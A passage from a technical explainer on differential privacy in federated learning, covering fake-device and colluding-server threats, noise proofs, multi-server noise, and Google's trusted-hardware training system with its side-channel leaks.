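Neither approach limits the number of dishonest clients in the population. Lotto relies on an independent service that registers every client's key. If the server can register many fake devices with that service, even honest random selection will pick them in proportion to their numbers. If 40% of devices are fake, a typical round of 100 clients would include about 40 of them, more than the 34 colluders that break secure aggregation in the earlier example.

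### Proving that the noise is there

Clients can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about their contributions without revealing them. In *Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation with Malicious Security* (Bangalore, Cheu and Venkitasubramaniam), each client proves that its noisy vector isn't longer than a set limit. This prevents one client from ruining the average with a huge value. It doesn't prove that the client added noise, since a vector without noise is usually shorter and also passes. The paper's privacy result therefore relies on the honest clients' noise, and ε grows by a factor of roughly √(n/(n − t)) when t of n clients are malicious, as in the table of honest clients above.

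A stronger proof could show that a client drew its noise correctly. That would help against clients who are careless, or who skip the noise but don't collude with the attacker. Boenisch and colleagues explain that it wouldn't stop a server that controls the other participants, because the server knows the noise its own devices added and can subtract it, even if they drew it correctly.

### Noise from several servers

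If the servers add the noise instead, client dropouts and collusion no longer affect the noise. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) presents such a system, Clover, with three servers run by separate organisations. As in DDP-SA, clients send the servers secret shares of their updates. Each server also draws its own noise and splits it into shares, so the servers can add the noise to the sum before anyone sees the result.

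A server can subtract the noise it drew, so the other servers' noise has to be enough on its own. In the running example, if any one of three servers may be dishonest, each has to add noise with a variance of 12.5. The total noise then has a standard deviation of √37.5 ≈ 6.1 instead of 5, however many clients take part. The guarantee fails if two servers collude.

Clover also uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether each server's noise follows the right distribution. This limits how far a dishonest server can shrink or distort its noise, but that server still knows the noise it generated. Together, Clover's protections against a dishonest server multiply the traffic between servers by about 2.7 and the servers' running time by up to 3.7, compared with a version for honest-but-curious servers.

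Bangalore and colleagues have the clients add the noise but spread the aggregation over several servers. The protocol needs at least five servers to tolerate one malicious server. Each client sends only one message and can then disconnect, which suits phones.

### What Google, Apple and Meta use

According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Google, Apple and Meta ran federated learning in production, but outsiders still had no good way to verify that a server applied differential privacy. Bangalore and colleagues list Apple, Google and Mozilla as users of Prio, a system in which several servers add up secret-shared values. Mozilla uses a modified version to collect web usage statistics, a simpler task than training a model.

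*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what Google has built, and also describes Apple's and Meta's systems. Apple's system trained models for Siri's speech recognition and the iPhone keyboard, but the paper doesn't describe its privacy protections. Meta's system, Papaya, computes updates on the phones and adds them up on the server inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor. All three companies also run large language models on servers inside such environments, but to answer users' requests, not for training.

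Google's older system combined secure aggregation, or a newer protocol called Willow, with noise shares from the phones. The correlated noise for its keyboard models did not protect the phones' data from Google itself. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Google looked beyond cryptographic aggregation because it scales poorly, is vulnerable to fake devices, and does not yet achieve the best possible trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

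Google first used trusted hardware for statistics. In Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues' *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), the hardware processes data about how people use generative AI. Another system discovers new words that people type on the keyboard. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described analytics as the main use in production. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues were reporting that Google also trained its keyboard models this way:

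1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in protected hardware. It checks that the key service's software appears in a public log.
2. It encrypts its training data and uploads it with a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. The policy has to be in the public log too.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to protected machines running one of those programs.
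4. The program trains the model, adds noise centrally and releases only noisy results.

The training data leaves the phone, but Google's engineers can't read it. Outsiders can inspect the program to see how it adds noise. The key service also prevents the operator from rerunning a round after releasing its model. Otherwise the operator could collect several copies of the same model with different noise and average them to reduce the noise.

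Since all the data is there before training starts, a phone can't drop out halfway through a round, and the program can space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. This matters for correlated noise, which works best when each phone takes part rarely. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English language model, with 6,500 phones per round and 5,000 rounds:

| | Old system | New system |
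|---|---|---|
| Most rounds for any one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a phone's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for μ = 0.68 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Daly and colleagues state the guarantee in concentrated differential privacy. The μ here is the equivalent for normal noise.

They then tested a new model on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Its μ was 0.66, compared with 1.13 for the model in use. Typing speed and how often people corrected suggestions stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days.

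With so many phones in a round, splitting the noise among them would have given each update very little protection on its own. The old English model used a noise multiplier of 7.38. If 6,500 phones had supplied that noise in equal shares, each share would have had a multiplier of 0.09, and an isolated update would have had a μ of about 11 in a single round.

### What trusted hardware still leaks

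In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Google Research says that its guarantees depend on the processors' protected environments working correctly. Phone users therefore have to trust the chip makers, mainly AMD and Intel, and the hardware must resist attacks by people with physical or administrative access to the machines.

The protection is not complete. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), all at Google, looked for ways a hypothetical insider could get around the differential privacy of the company's own platform. They studied programs that count records by category, such as the number of users per app and operating system. An insider can't read the encrypted messages between the protected machines but can see how long they are. In an early version, a message was 190 bytes long if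 a user's record fell into an existing category and 217 bytes if it created a new one. An insider who filled the other categories with fake records could tell which had happened. Memory use revealed similar information.

Bell-Clark and colleagues stopped message lengths from leaking information by adding random padding, calibrated like any other noise, and proposed a similar method for memory. The timing of messages and the pattern of memory access can also leak information, which they leave to future research. The published attacks were on counting programs rather than model training, but training runs on the same kind of hardware.

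The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so the privacy accounting can't include any benefit from secret sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this by shuffling the uploads or loading more than the program needs. So far they have trained models of up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones may need protected GPUs.

Phones that add noise shares keep a weak local guarantee even if everything else fails. With trusted hardware, phones upload encrypted training data without adding noise, so differential privacy no longer protects the data if someone extracts it from the hardware or obtains the keys.
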